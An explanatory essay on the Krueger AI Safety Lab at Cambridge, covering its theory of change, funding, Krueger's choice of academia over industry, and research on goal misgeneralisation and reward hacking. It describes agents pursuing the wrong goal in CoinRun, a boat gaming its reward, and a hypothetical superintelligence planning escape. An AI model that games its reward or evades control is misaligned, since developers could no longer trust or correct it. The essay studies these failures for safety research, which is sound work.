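# The Krueger AI Safety Lab and the case for AI safety research in universities

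## What was the Krueger AI Safety Lab, and how was it meant to reduce the risk from AI?

The Krueger AI Safety Lab (KASL) was a research group in the engineering department of the University of Cambridge. David Krueger, a machine-learning (ML) researcher, ran it from 2021 until he left Cambridge in 2024. The group consisted of one professor, a handful of PhD students and some interns. It studied how AI systems come to do things their designers never intended. Krueger ran it because he thought such systems could one day cause human extinction. His strategy was to tackle that risk with the ordinary tools of a university, at a time when very few academic groups worked on it.

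Krueger studied deep learning in Montreal from 2013 to 2021, with Yoshua Bengio among his supervisors. Deep learning means training large neural networks on data, and nearly all of today's AI uses it. Before that he took a mathematics degree at Reed College, according to *David Krueger*, a profile from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. In 2018 he was an intern on the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI company in London. In *David Krueger*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, he wrote that he went into AI because he feared what advanced systems might do to society, and extinction in particular.

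Cambridge hired Krueger in 2021 as an assistant professor in the Computational and Biological Learning Lab (CBL), a larger unit in the engineering department. He was also a research affiliate of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. By November 2023 he was also a research director of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, a government body that was working out how to evaluate advanced models. He described that work in a University of Cambridge interview, *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023). In 2024 he moved back to the University of Montreal.

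The lab's name appears late in the public documents. Donors in 2021 called it "David Krueger's Research Group", and in November 2023 the university's interviewer still called it only "a research group". The full name appears in a January 2024 advertisement for interns, the Krueger AI Safety Lab's *Krueger Lab AI Safety Internship 2024* (2024). That same year ERA, a Cambridge fellowship programme, listed the lab as a partner alongside two established research centres. "KASL" is therefore strictly accurate only for the last year or so, though it is a convenient label for the whole period.

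### Alignment, extinction and how a research group works

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The problem arises because developers don't write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They choose data and a score, and training adjusts the network until it scores well. The network may end up scoring well in a way its developers would have rejected. In an interview with the University of Cambridge, Krueger gave the example of an artificial recommendation system that was meant to match content to users. It learned to make the users more predictable, which raised its score without improving its recommendations.

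Existential risk, or "x-risk", is the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Krueger tied the term to AI systems that have gone out of control on his page at the Computational and Biological Learning Lab. Alignment bears on this risk because a system with the wrong goal is a nuisance while people can switch it off or correct it, but a much more serious problem once it is capable enough to prevent them.

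In a university research group, the professor raises money, chooses PhD students and supervises them for three or four years while they write papers. In machine learning, the papers that count go mostly to a few conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML ("ML venues" for short), where other researchers in the field decide which papers to accept. Students leave with a doctorate and a publication record, which largely determines what jobs they can get next. The professor's own record brings in more grants and better applicants. The group therefore produces trained researchers as well as papers, and Krueger's strategy needed both.

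### The theory of change

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an activity is supposed to bring about its goal. Krueger laid out most of his in a podcast interview in January 2023, when he spoke to Trazzi (2023), in *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions*. With the part that a university lab plays added at the end, it runs:

1. Technical research can make AI systems better aligned, but it will not make them safe enough to remove the existential risk.
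2. People must therefore be able to agree not to develop, or not to deploy, some kinds of system.
3. Such an agreement needs wide support, in academia and in society, far beyond those who already worry about extinction.
4. A university group can help to build that support, while also doing the technical research and training people to continue it.

The rest of the argument depends on Krueger's pessimism about alignment. He told Trazzi that he did not think the problem could be solved, because researchers would do "better and better" but still fall short of the very high bar for existential safety. Many people in the field would dispute that forecast. Someone who expects alignment techniques to keep pace with AI systems has much less need of the remaining steps, and would do better to put all their effort into technical work. Krueger wrote to the Future of Life Institute that such work might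 be important but was unlikely to be decisive.

Krueger had a further reason, which does not depend on how far the research gets. Making a system safer usually makes it perform less well, and he told Trazzi that most of the risk comes from how developers handle that trade-off when they build and release systems. Better research eases the trade-off but doesn't remove it, so at any given state of knowledge a developer can still gain an edge by being less careful. In a December talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) gave the example of keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person checks what the system does, which becomes very expensive as systems do more.

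He added in the talk that safety is a common good, a textbook case in which private actors spend too little. Suppose a company spends *c* on safety, the benefit to humanity is worth *b*, and the company receives a share *s* of that benefit. The spending is worthwhile for humanity if *b* is greater than *c*, but for the company only if *sb* is greater than *c*. With extinction at stake, *b* is enormous but *s* is tiny, so there are many precautions that everyone would want but no single company would buy.

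Reducing the risk therefore requires agreement, and in the Future of Life Institute statement Krueger describes advanced AI as an "unprecedented global coordination challenge". This step assumes that three conditions can be met. First, people have to be able to tell which systems the agreement covers. Krueger thought this was a central difficulty. "Automated decision-making" seemed to him a crisper category than "artificial intelligence", but neither was fine-grained enough to regulate by. Second, people need a way to find out whether a given system is dangerous. In late 2023 Krueger told the University of Cambridge interviewer that the science of evaluating advanced models was immature and that companies mostly "mark their own homework". A new way of prompting a model, or further training after the test, can bring out abilities that testers missed. Third, governments have to hold back from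 something that may add to their national power. In 2023 Krueger saw an opportunity to set international rules, which he expected to shrink as AI became part of essential services.

The agreement might also have to last indefinitely, if alignment never reaches the bar. Krueger spoke of choosing not to deploy certain systems "right now", which sounds like a postponement while researchers catch up. Indefinite restraint is much harder to ask of competing companies and states than a pause. That difficulty may be why his interests extended to mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested parties still arrive at a good result.

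Universities matter for turning agreement into wide support. Krueger told Trazzi that the "die hard people" who were already convinced could not do this alone. He also thought that ML researchers and people working on existential safety understood each other poorly, and he blamed both sides. Many in the second group belonged to a non-academic safety community of researchers who worked at nonprofits or independently and published mainly on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

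Although companies build the most powerful systems, the opinion of academics matters partly because, as Krueger predicted in the Future of Life Institute statement, governing AI would take substantial involvement from AI experts. A government that wants to restrict a technology has to ask somebody what the technology can do, and the restriction is unlikely to survive if most experts dismiss the danger. This argument assumes that academics can be persuaded, that officials will listen to them over the companies, and that it all happens soon enough. A doctorate takes years, and Krueger himself warned the University of Cambridge interviewer that "we may not have much time".

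Krueger doubted technical solutions but ran a technical lab, partly because a technical paper can also show where those solutions fail. He said in the same interview that he looked for problems with no known technical fix, to make researchers and regulators aware of them. Showing that a training method fails contributes to alignment research. It also provides a reason, of a kind ML researchers are used to weighing, to think that some systems should be delayed.

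Adam Gleave, who assessed Krueger's 2021 application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supported the group, gave a different account of what a lab was for in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report. Gleave wrote that only one academic lab then had a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Students who cared about the subject often ended up in groups that worked on something else. A dedicated lab would let them work on safety during the PhD, and Gleave guessed that this would save each of them six months to a year of reading and clarifying their ideas afterwards. Gleave thought the largest benefit, though among the least certain, was that a lab could reach people outside effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible from which a large share of safety researchers then came. It could recruit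 students who had barely encountered the topic and shift the views of senior colleagues.

Only that last benefit relates directly to Krueger's third step. The others are reasons to have more technical safety researchers, which is most valuable if technical research can succeed. Krueger and the fund could both support the lab for different reasons, and it could do well by one standard and badly by the other.

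### Seven students and no agenda

By January 2023 Krueger had seven PhD students, who steered their own projects rather than being assigned parts of a plan. He tried to gather talented people who understood machine learning, cared about the risk from AI and would be pleasant to work with, and see what came of it. He told Trazzi that "agenda" was "a very grandiose term", and that machine learning researchers of his seniority would more often say they were pursuing a few directions.

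This fits the theory of change fairly well. If no technical line of work is likely to solve the problem, there is less reason to commit the whole group to one, and students who choose their own problems practise a skill they will need later. The drawback is that seven separate projects may achieve little together. Krueger's listed interests at the Computational and Biological Learning Lab were broad. They included reward modelling, in which a system learns from human judgements what to aim for, how large models generalise beyond their training data, and how to prevent the release of harmful systems. In 2024 the Krueger AI Safety Lab advertised paid internships that could be done from anywhere and covered governance as well as technical questions.

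The list also included "speculative concerns" about future AI, which Krueger wanted to elaborate and evaluate. He gave Trazzi an example. Some people on LessWrong imagined a superintelligent system that answers one yes-or-no question a day, notices tiny rounding errors in its own hardware, works out from them what the outside world is like, and plans its escape. Krueger's intuition was that this would not happen, but he wanted to test it by finding out how much a system can infer about the world from very limited data, and at what point it can narrow the possibilities down to a set that includes the real one. A negative result would not entirely reassure him, because a system might hold many possible pictures of the world and lack only the data to choose between them. Such a system could become far more capable soon after somebody let it out. An ML researcher who found the original story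 absurd could still work on the question in this form.

### Money and processors

Three grants in 2021 funded the group's start. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that counted AI among its main concerns, recommended $250,000 over four years. The largest grant came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,000,000 from him for the group's general support, his fourth-largest grant in that round. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $200,000 in start-up money, on the understanding that the group would repay it with the first $120,000 of any Survival and Flourishing Fund money. If the payments went as planned, the three grants left the group with $1.33 million after the repayment.

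The start-up grant was for salaries as well as computing, and Krueger could spend it as he liked. One reason for this was that his job offer had come after many of the deadlines for PhD funding, so that year's applicants had missed most of their chances, and international students in Britain had few to begin with. Gleave saw a risk that Krueger might use the money to support a student whom the fund would have turned down. He accepted that risk because a professor who already has funding can make an offer before a rival university does.

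The other reason was a shortage of compute, the processors and processor time that AI research needs. Neural networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and the CBL had around two per student, spread across small servers and workstations. A student there confirmed to Gleave that this limited which experiments people could attempt and wasted their time. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *David Krueger*, a later summary by the same grantmaking team, reports that Krueger's own group had fewer than two GPUs per member, none of them state of the art. This is a handicap for research on how networks generalise, because a typical experiment involves training the same network many times under slightly different conditions.

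Krueger received more funding in April 2022, as one of 24 named recipients in a $16.6 million round for alignment work on deep learning. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records the round but not the individual amounts. Open Philanthropy gave £5,000 to Usman Anwar for research with Krueger. It also recommended $140,050 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports academic groups, to collaborate with Krueger. Open Philanthropy had earlier funded the same charity's work with the Berkeley lab, explaining that universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help, which a charity can simply provide.

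## Why did Krueger choose a university over an AI company?

Krueger gave his reasons in March 2021, soon after he got the Cambridge job, in a forum post called *AI x-risk reduction*. He had leaned towards academia for more than three years, though many people who worried about extinction from AI thought companies were a better place to work on reducing that risk. He acknowledged that companies offer more resources and fewer duties outside research. He also accepted that they were the most likely to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and that an employee might influence how a company develops and releases it. He thought both arguments were good but "far from definitive". He recommended that anyone they did convince join either Google or a Chinese company. He thought Google was arguably the most likely to develop AGI, and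 hardly any safety researchers were joining it.

Krueger compared universities only with companies, not with nonprofits, and one commenter suggested that the debate needed a "something else" category. His argument also has little to do with Cambridge and nothing to do with engineering; an engineering department happened to make him a good enough offer. When a commenter asked how much a top-20 university mattered, Krueger replied that his cut-off had been somewhere between the top 50 and the top 100 worldwide, below which he would have reconsidered academia.

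### Personal fit and a better place to speak from

Some of Krueger's reasons were personal and may apply to few others. He didn't much like coding, didn't see himself as a theoretician and didn't want a boss. He had more ideas than he could pursue alone, and he wanted to spend most of his time managing people, writing and giving talks. Someone with other tastes could choose a company instead. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, Zellers describes turning down every academic offer, partly because OpenAI seemed the best place to do the work Zellers cared about.

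A tenure-track post is a university job that becomes permanent if the holder passes review. Krueger thought that one at a top-20 university carried more status than a research job at a company, and that many academics regarded employees of big technology companies as sell-outs. He wrote in *AI x-risk reduction* that companies would not support many kinds of outspoken advocacy and were unlikely to back rules that threatened their core business. He thought that "radical governance solutions" and political activism alongside the critics of big tech were probably necessary. It would be awkward for an employee of a technology company to campaign for such solutions with those critics.

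Later accounts from inside the companies mostly support him. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that DeepMind and OpenAI clamped down around 2022 on what their staff could publish. One anonymous former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications, and colleagues avoiding projects that they might not get clearance to publish. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, so the restrictions were probably milder when Krueger made his choice than they later became.

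Krueger conceded that you would have more influence inside a company than at a university if you joined the project that eventually builds transformative AI. But it is hard to know in advance which project that will be.

### Ten researchers against three

Krueger's only numerical argument was about mentoring. By his "quick estimate", an academic can produce about ten new researchers in five years and someone in industry about three. He expected this to give academia a much higher rate of exponential growth, since new researchers can train others.

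How much the gap widens depends on where the trainees go. If, for illustration, every trainee trains as many people as their mentor did, the academic's ten trainees produce 100 researchers and the company researcher's three produce nine. But if all ten of the academic's trainees join companies, each trains three people instead of ten, and the second generation is 30. If a share *a* of the ten become academics and a share *i* go into industry, the second generation is 10 × (10*a* + 3*i*).

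Purdue CS's *Eleven Tips for Choosing Academia as a Career* cites 2018 estimates by the Computing Research Association that about 57% of new PhDs took jobs in industry and fewer than 20% took tenure-track posts in the United States. With these realistic shares, *a* = 0.2 and *i* = 0.57, the second generation is about 37.

| Where the trainees go | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
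| Academic's trainees all become academics | 10 | 100 |
| Academic's trainees follow the 2018 shares | 10 | about 37 |
| Academic's trainees all join companies | 10 | 30 |
| Company researcher's trainees all stay in companies | 3 | 9 |

If every graduate leaves for a company, the professor's lead stays at about three to one, since thirty against nine is the same ratio as ten against three. At the 2018 shares, the lead grows only to about four to one. The exponential part of the argument therefore depends almost entirely on an unusually large share of students staying in universities to supervise, and people in the field have worried about movement out of universities. In a later forum discussion of whether young safety researchers undervalue doctorates, one participant complained that willing supervisors were "evaporating into industry positions". Another offered to bet that companies would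 train many more alignment researchers than universities.

The Cambridge group had seven PhD students and was on course to match the first-generation figure. It is less clear who should count as a researcher Krueger produced. ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows* lists Karim Abdel Sadek, an intern at the lab who was also a master's student in Amsterdam and had already done research in theoretical computer science. Fazl Barez, whom ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* describes as an affiliate of the lab, already held a research fellowship at Oxford. Crediting either researcher to Krueger alone would overstate his role.

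The second generation, the students of Krueger's students, can hardly exist yet. A PhD student who started in 2021 would have finished around 2025, often with some years as a postdoctoral researcher before a faculty post. That person's students would graduate around 2030 at the earliest. Krueger did not keep supervising at full strength for that long either. He moved to Montreal, where Mila's *Portrait of David Scott Krueger* lists him as supervising again, but he is on leave for 2026 and is not taking new students.

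Krueger's figures also leave out what the trainees would have done otherwise. Gleave expected a dedicated lab to save each student six months to a year. If all ten trainees would have entered safety research anyway, that adds up to five to ten extra years of work, which is useful but far less than ten extra careers. Krueger's estimate looks much better for students who would otherwise never have worked on safety, but a professor is no longer their only option. Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

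One commenter objected that tenure-track posts at top universities are very scarce, so they are harder to get than company jobs. This didn't affect Krueger, who already had an offer. For other people, the reply was that an unsuccessful applicant can still join a company. If *p* is the chance of getting the academic post, the expected number of trainees is 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which never falls below three. Trying for the post does take time, perhaps a couple of years of postdoctoral work.

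### Good research, early research and large models

The most detailed disagreement came from a commenter who writes the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field. This commenter expected the field to grow more through good research, which opens up problems for other people to tackle, than through direct mentoring, which ordinary PhD programmes could supply. Early research might also matter more than later research, which would favour companies, because the commenter thought people could do better work sooner there. Company employees could also give away much of their salary. The commenter found advocacy the most persuasive of Krueger's arguments.

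Krueger replied that the usual advantages of industry depend a good deal on personal fit and the kind of research, and that he had basically ignored salary. He did not answer the points about good and early research in the thread, but *AI x-risk reduction* partly answers them. He accepted that people should concentrate on research if they have a clear agenda, a worked-out account of how it reduces the risk, and good grounds for thinking that they personally make a large difference. He did not think he was such a person, because any technical work he could imagine doing seemed to have "a fairly marginal impact". He thought that for most people, influencing others could easily matter more. If he judged his own research correctly, the objection may apply to the person who raised it but not to him.

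Another commenter raised the problem of access to computing power. In natural-language processing, many people thought that almost all the important work of the previous three years had come from industry, and some safety research seemed to need the same large models. For example, a safety proposal called debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which is hard to test with systems that argue badly. A professor in this area might do no important research and contribute only by training students, who would then leave for companies.

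Krueger answered that academics could form partnerships with companies or campaign for large government funding. He was also more optimistic than most people about toy problems (deliberately simple versions of a research question), even for research on debate. Scaling laws, which describe how performance changes as models grow, might help researchers apply results from small models to large ones.

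In September 2022, a year into the job, he added that being at a company might be less of an advantage than it looked. He had the impression that large models were still clunky to work with there, that retraining them was very expensive, and that companies favoured big group projects, which he assumed their leaders directed. Someone replying about DeepMind agreed about the expense and the big projects but called the rest "mostly false", saying that for common uses, researchers there could reuse solutions their colleagues had written.

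The gap in compute has since become enormous. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 graphics processors and hundreds of millions of dollars. That is far out of reach for a group as short of processors as Krueger's was at Cambridge, and neither partnerships nor toy problems would enable it to train such a model. But university researchers can still study models that others have trained. In interviews in April and June 2026, reported in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger told Mattila that, based on past experience, an open-source version of a powerful system appears within roughly a year, perhaps sooner. Researchers can do a lot with a model they can download, though running the largest ones still takes serious hardware.

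Many researchers nevertheless believe they have to join a company. Krueger told Transformer that people feel this way if they want to work on state-of-the-art models, and that without access "it feels like the work you're doing is less relevant". According to the article, access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do. Researchers who believe they have to join a company therefore overestimate the access a job there provides. The belief can still harm a strategy built on university mentoring, because students who hold it will leave whether or not it is true.

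### Should one plan for short timelines or long ones?

Krueger expected the main dispute to be about timelines, which are estimates of how many years remain until AGI or dangerously capable AI. Timelines matter here because the benefits of mentoring come slowly. He thought that for someone starting a tenure-track job, academia "starts to look like a clear win within 5-10 years", so only someone quite confident in very short timelines should prefer industry. He agreed with a commenter that the range would be more like 10 to 15 years for someone starting a PhD.

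In his 2022 update, Krueger developed a second reason for planning around longer timelines. He argued that it is a mistake to put all one's effort into the timeline that seems most likely. He thought people should also consider how much they can achieve under each timeline (its tractability) and how few others are working on it (its neglectedness). Krueger found it plausible that "we are just screwed on short timelines" and that somewhat longer ones offered a better chance. Short timelines might also already be getting more than their share of attention, because so many people were focusing only on the timeline they thought most likely.

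One commenter thought the point about neglectedness was backwards. If dangerous AI is 20 years away, many more people will have worked on the problem by the time it arrives than if it is five years away. At the field's pace of growth, total effort might be almost 1,000 times as large. A field that doubles every eighteen months grows by about that much in the extra fifteen years. One person's contribution would then matter less, so on neglectedness alone, work that helps in the five-year case could be worth 1,000 times as much.

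The case for the longer timeline would hold only if tractability made up the difference, which the commenter doubted. If nobody knows how much work alignment needs, and it is as likely to need between 10 and 100 units as between 100 and 1,000, then each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. An extra researcher therefore helps much more in a small field, because one person brings it closer to the next doubling. One could reject this conclusion only by knowing almost exactly how hard the problem is, or by believing that the chance of success without extra effort is far below 1%. Krueger is pessimistic about alignment, so he might be close to the second view.

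The commenter's overall guess, a tenfold penalty for each decade that a benefit is delayed, was milder than the figure of 1,000. It combined a factor of 20 for neglectedness with an offsetting factor of two for tractability. A second commenter had guessed a factor of three to five per decade but did not find ten crazy. Over the fifteen years between the two cases, the first guess comes to a factor of about 32 and the second to a factor of between 5 and 11.

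The commenter also allowed that very effective efforts to build up the field could outweigh the penalty, so the dispute again depends on mentoring. If the value of a benefit falls by a factor of ten per decade, a five-year delay divides it by about three. Even after that reduction, a professor who gives up five years of direct research easily makes up for it by bringing in ten people who would otherwise never have worked on safety. Helping ten people start six months to a year sooner probably isn't enough, because the five to ten years gained count for only about one and a half to three. Whether the lab reaches people nobody else would have reached therefore matters more than the date of AGI.

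*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a later analysis by the research organisation Forethought, takes a position between the two sides. It concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if the critical period is two to ten years away, and that direct work has the most leverage at the shorter end of that range. Longer timelines leave more time to build up resources and understanding. Forethought also considers how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover. More time would help society handle other problems, but it would probably leave authoritarian countries in control of more of that future.

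### The choice in late 2026

Academia was to be a clear win after five to ten years, which, counted from 2021, means between 2026 and 2031. Krueger's estimate of when superhuman AI will arrive now falls within that range. He told Mattila it would arrive "probably within four years", which means by about 2030. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that superintelligence was about five years away if nobody intervenes, and in 2026 the podcast For Humanity summarised his view as less than five years to change course.

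The date these figures imply has hardly changed since 2012. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls that a course on deep learning in late 2012 cut his estimate from at least a century to "a couple of decades", which pointed to the early 2030s. On his current estimate, superhuman AI would come about nine years after he took the Cambridge job. By his own rule, choosing a university in 2021 was reasonable, and he would have time to see a first generation of students graduate, though perhaps not a second.

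Other forecasts of the date are not firm enough to overturn that. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Daniel Kokotajlo of the same group then published a further update for the first quarter of 2026. A forecast that can move by three to five years in a single revision is a poor guide to a choice that depends on a five-year threshold. To deal with this uncertainty, Forethought's *Broad Timelines* proposes starting from the point at which AI changes civilisation, for instance by becoming able to take over if misaligned, and preferring plans that produce results before then.

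Krueger expects superhuman AI in about 2030, just when a PhD started now would become useful. That is four years away, less than the five years a new professor needed and far less than the 10 to 15 he accepted for a new PhD student. The rule that favoured a university in 2021 therefore favours a company for people who share his estimate and are choosing today. But his objections to working for a company still stand, and he has not joined one. He is spending his leave at a nonprofit, a kind of employer he left out of his 2021 comparison.

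## Why publish at machine-learning conferences, and what did that involve?

Krueger's group was supposed to win over ML researchers, so it had to publish in the venues they read. In March 2023, he urged the non-academic safety community to do the same in a short forum post that recounted a few conversations from the year before. Krueger would tell people to write up their work properly and try to publish it in ML venues. They replied that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. When he pressed them, they said they didn't know how to write ML papers, and finally that they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

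In response to these excuses, he argued that people the researchers had never met might have valuable expertise, and that the ML community was taking the risks more seriously as AI advanced. He said anyone who couldn't write a paper could learn, or hire someone who could. He saw the lack of time and motivation as an incentive problem, and concluded that funders should make their money conditional on legible work, meaning research that outside academics can read, check and cite.

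Krueger then suggested, in what he called a cynical explanation, that not publishing gives a researcher a kind of moat. Anyone who wants to enter the area has to talk to that researcher, and nobody with more skill and experience demolishes the work or makes it obsolete. Commenters objected that forum posts are free to read, while many journals charge for access. However, Transformer notes that new members of the Alignment Forum must earn the trust of existing ones before they can post, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough. One commenter thought boredom was a better explanation, saying that people exaggerate the drawbacks of academic writing and peer review because they find them tedious. Krueger replied that he was describing an effect and not accusing anyone of a motive. Boredom does seem the simpler explanation, and the case for publishing doesn't depend on the moat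 argument.

It does need readers whom the forums don't reach. One commenter had shown forum articles to people working in machine learning. They tended to say either that they had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that, or that the text had too little connection to code and mathematics for them to judge it. Another commenter, who had moved from academia into mainstream ML research, often found LessWrong posts harder to follow than papers and had heard the same from colleagues. These are anecdotes from people who agreed with Krueger. But forum writers can't easily notice the problem themselves, because readers who give up on a post seldom leave a comment.

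### What does a paper cost?

The most persistent critic in the thread worked full-time on alignment, drawing on neuroscience, and had published no peer-reviewed papers about it in two years. They saw three separate tasks: working ideas out, explaining them to people already worried about extinction, and explaining them to ML researchers. The commenter argued that, for some projects, getting into a conference might halve the time left for research and for discussing it with close colleagues. The loss could be larger if aiming for a conference changed which problem a researcher chose. The commenter expected academics like Krueger to keep talking to ML researchers anyway, and good ideas to spread gradually through them.

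Other estimates of the time publishing takes are lower. In a separate forum debate about Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on alignment, an interpretability researcher (someone who studies the inner workings of neural networks) said that aiming seriously for academic publication took more than 10–20% of a project. An opponent accepted that it could take 10–20%, but said that this work often made the writing much clearer and the results more rigorous. The opponent estimated that pure waste, such as reformatting the text or running an experiment with a known outcome to satisfy a reviewer, took no more than 5%.

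The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Writing up and revising finished research may take a fifth of the work on a project, which many people could spare. Choosing a different problem to please reviewers could be a much greater loss, and the interpretability researcher also considered it the biggest one. Krueger's advice is therefore safest for people who pick their problem first and think about the conference afterwards.

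A commenter who wrote for both forums and journals replied that researchers were wrong to weigh only the benefits and drawbacks to themselves. Publication mostly benefits other people, so authors who reason this way will publish too little. Krueger makes the same kind of argument about companies and safety spending, but it is weaker here because somebody who took up alignment to prevent extinction presumably already counts the benefit to others.

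The same commenter also replied that people can easily believe they are making real progress when their work repeats research they have never heard of or has gaps they haven't noticed, and reviewers would quickly dismiss it. This reply is harder to answer, because researchers who don't know what they have missed can't correct for it by estimating the drawbacks more carefully.

The critic thought that a blog post without insider jargon had about as good a chance as a paper of reaching ML researchers, for far less work. The critic had tried something similar with neuroscientists, writing posts for them, emailing them about their papers, and giving a talk to anyone who asked. As a result, far more neuroscientists knew the ideas in the posts than a newcomer could normally expect. Some said the critic might be the first person outside their own circle and the referees to have read their paper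 closely. The reply was that few people are so proactive, and that the critic had a PhD, while a beginner without one needs some record that strangers can check. Both sides saw merit in a compromise of posting a paper on arXiv, a free online archive where researchers share papers before peer review. This gives the work an academic form without the wait, but brings less feedback.

A separate objection to the funding proposal was that thousands of academics already depend on producing legible work, so a dozen more would make little difference. One reply was that nobody pays those thousands to work on the right problems. This reply supports funding academics who will work on safety, as Krueger's donors did, at least as much as it supports putting pressure on people outside universities.

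### Does rigour shut out new ideas?

Krueger had made a related claim in September 2022, in an update on his choice of career. He wrote that researchers could bring outside ideas into the academic mainstream if they treated them with enough technical rigour. ML researchers could then build on the work, and without such standards it was much harder to tell whether one was making progress. He took rigour to mean either formal definitions and proofs, or experiments that were well designed, described and interpreted. He thought LessWrong users had endorsed some arguments that were simply wrong because they relied on unstated assumptions, such as that AIs will be "rational agents". He thought ML researchers noticed this and concluded that the forum's users were at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but feel sure of themselves.

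One commenter agreed from experience. People had often told this commenter that certain topics were unpublishable, which was rarely true, though unfamiliar ideas took more explanation and justification. The commenter also thought that computer science was too dismissive of speculative work, and that ML reviewers cared too much about new algorithms and too little about how existing systems fail, a bias that would hurt a group like Krueger's. Krueger agreed that academia had blind spots, but said that many senior researchers already disagreed with the emphasis on algorithms.

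Another participant replied that the dismissiveness resulted directly from the rigour, because people can see the progress a rigorous field has made but not the progress it missed by neglecting vague ideas. This participant suggested demanding rigour in only half of a researcher's publications, and wanted clarity to be the forums' standard. Krueger doubted that people could be very clear about many of these subjects without definitions or experiments.

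A rule of thumb from the same discussion avoids much of the dispute. A very new idea can be rough, because its author mainly wants to know whether it is promising. Once there is a large literature and people are talking past each other, it is time to formalise. The example was mesa-optimisation, the idea that a trained model might contain a process that searches for ways to reach some goal, possibly not the one its developers intended. People had argued about this for years without agreeing on what would count as a case of it.

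### The coin at the end of the level

A related worry was that a trained system might stay competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. People outside academia had been discussing this since at least 2016. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, basing two of the experiments on ideas from the Alignment Forum. They presented the final version at ICML in 2022. Their experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

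Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, on 100,000 automatically generated levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach.

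The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually past the coin. In training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward, and the agent had learned to go right.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels, and the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. This was only slightly better than a crude program that just moved or jumped to the right, which got the coin 55.50% of the time by running into it. Armstrong and colleagues thought the difference of 3.63 percentage points might come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

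Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to head for the end wall or simply to head right, since the two would have looked the same. They made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, it went through to the right. Their training method uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference to it. The agent and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals.

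Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent coped with coins anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20%. So the remedy is simple if developers know which two things coincide in their training data. The experimenters knew because they had arranged it, but developers would have to guess in a complicated real task. Armstrong and colleagues gave the example of a language model that learns from samples of helpful and harmless answers, and then is so helpful that it explains how to hotwire a car.

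Krueger's part in this paper shows what publication involved. He joined after the first preprint, when the CoinRun demonstration already existed. He made major contributions to the writing, proposed one more experiment and suggested a formal definition. Under that definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent's reward is low but its path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal than by a fixed rule for reacting to its surroundings. In a small grid world, this comparison gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to paths that led reliably to the wrong square, and about 7% to paths that mostly wandered.

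However, the researchers scripted those paths and acknowledged that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The definition made the idea more precise but added little to the main result, which came from moving the coin. Krueger's extra experiment was more informative. An agent learned to find cheese in a maze, and the researchers varied the size of the region in the top right corner where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, so slightly varying the cheese's position was not always enough to prevent this.

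Each training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Even a group with as few processors as Krueger's could do that, which supports his optimism about toy problems.

### A theorem about imperfect rewards

In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. In reward hacking, the reward is an imperfect stand-in, or proxy, for what people want, and the system does well by the proxy but badly by the true standard. In one well-known example, a boat in a racing game circled, collecting bonus items, instead of finishing the race. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy cannot be hacked in this way. Krueger and Joar Skalse contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS.

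Call a rule for choosing actions a policy, and write *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy score but lowers the true score. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true score.

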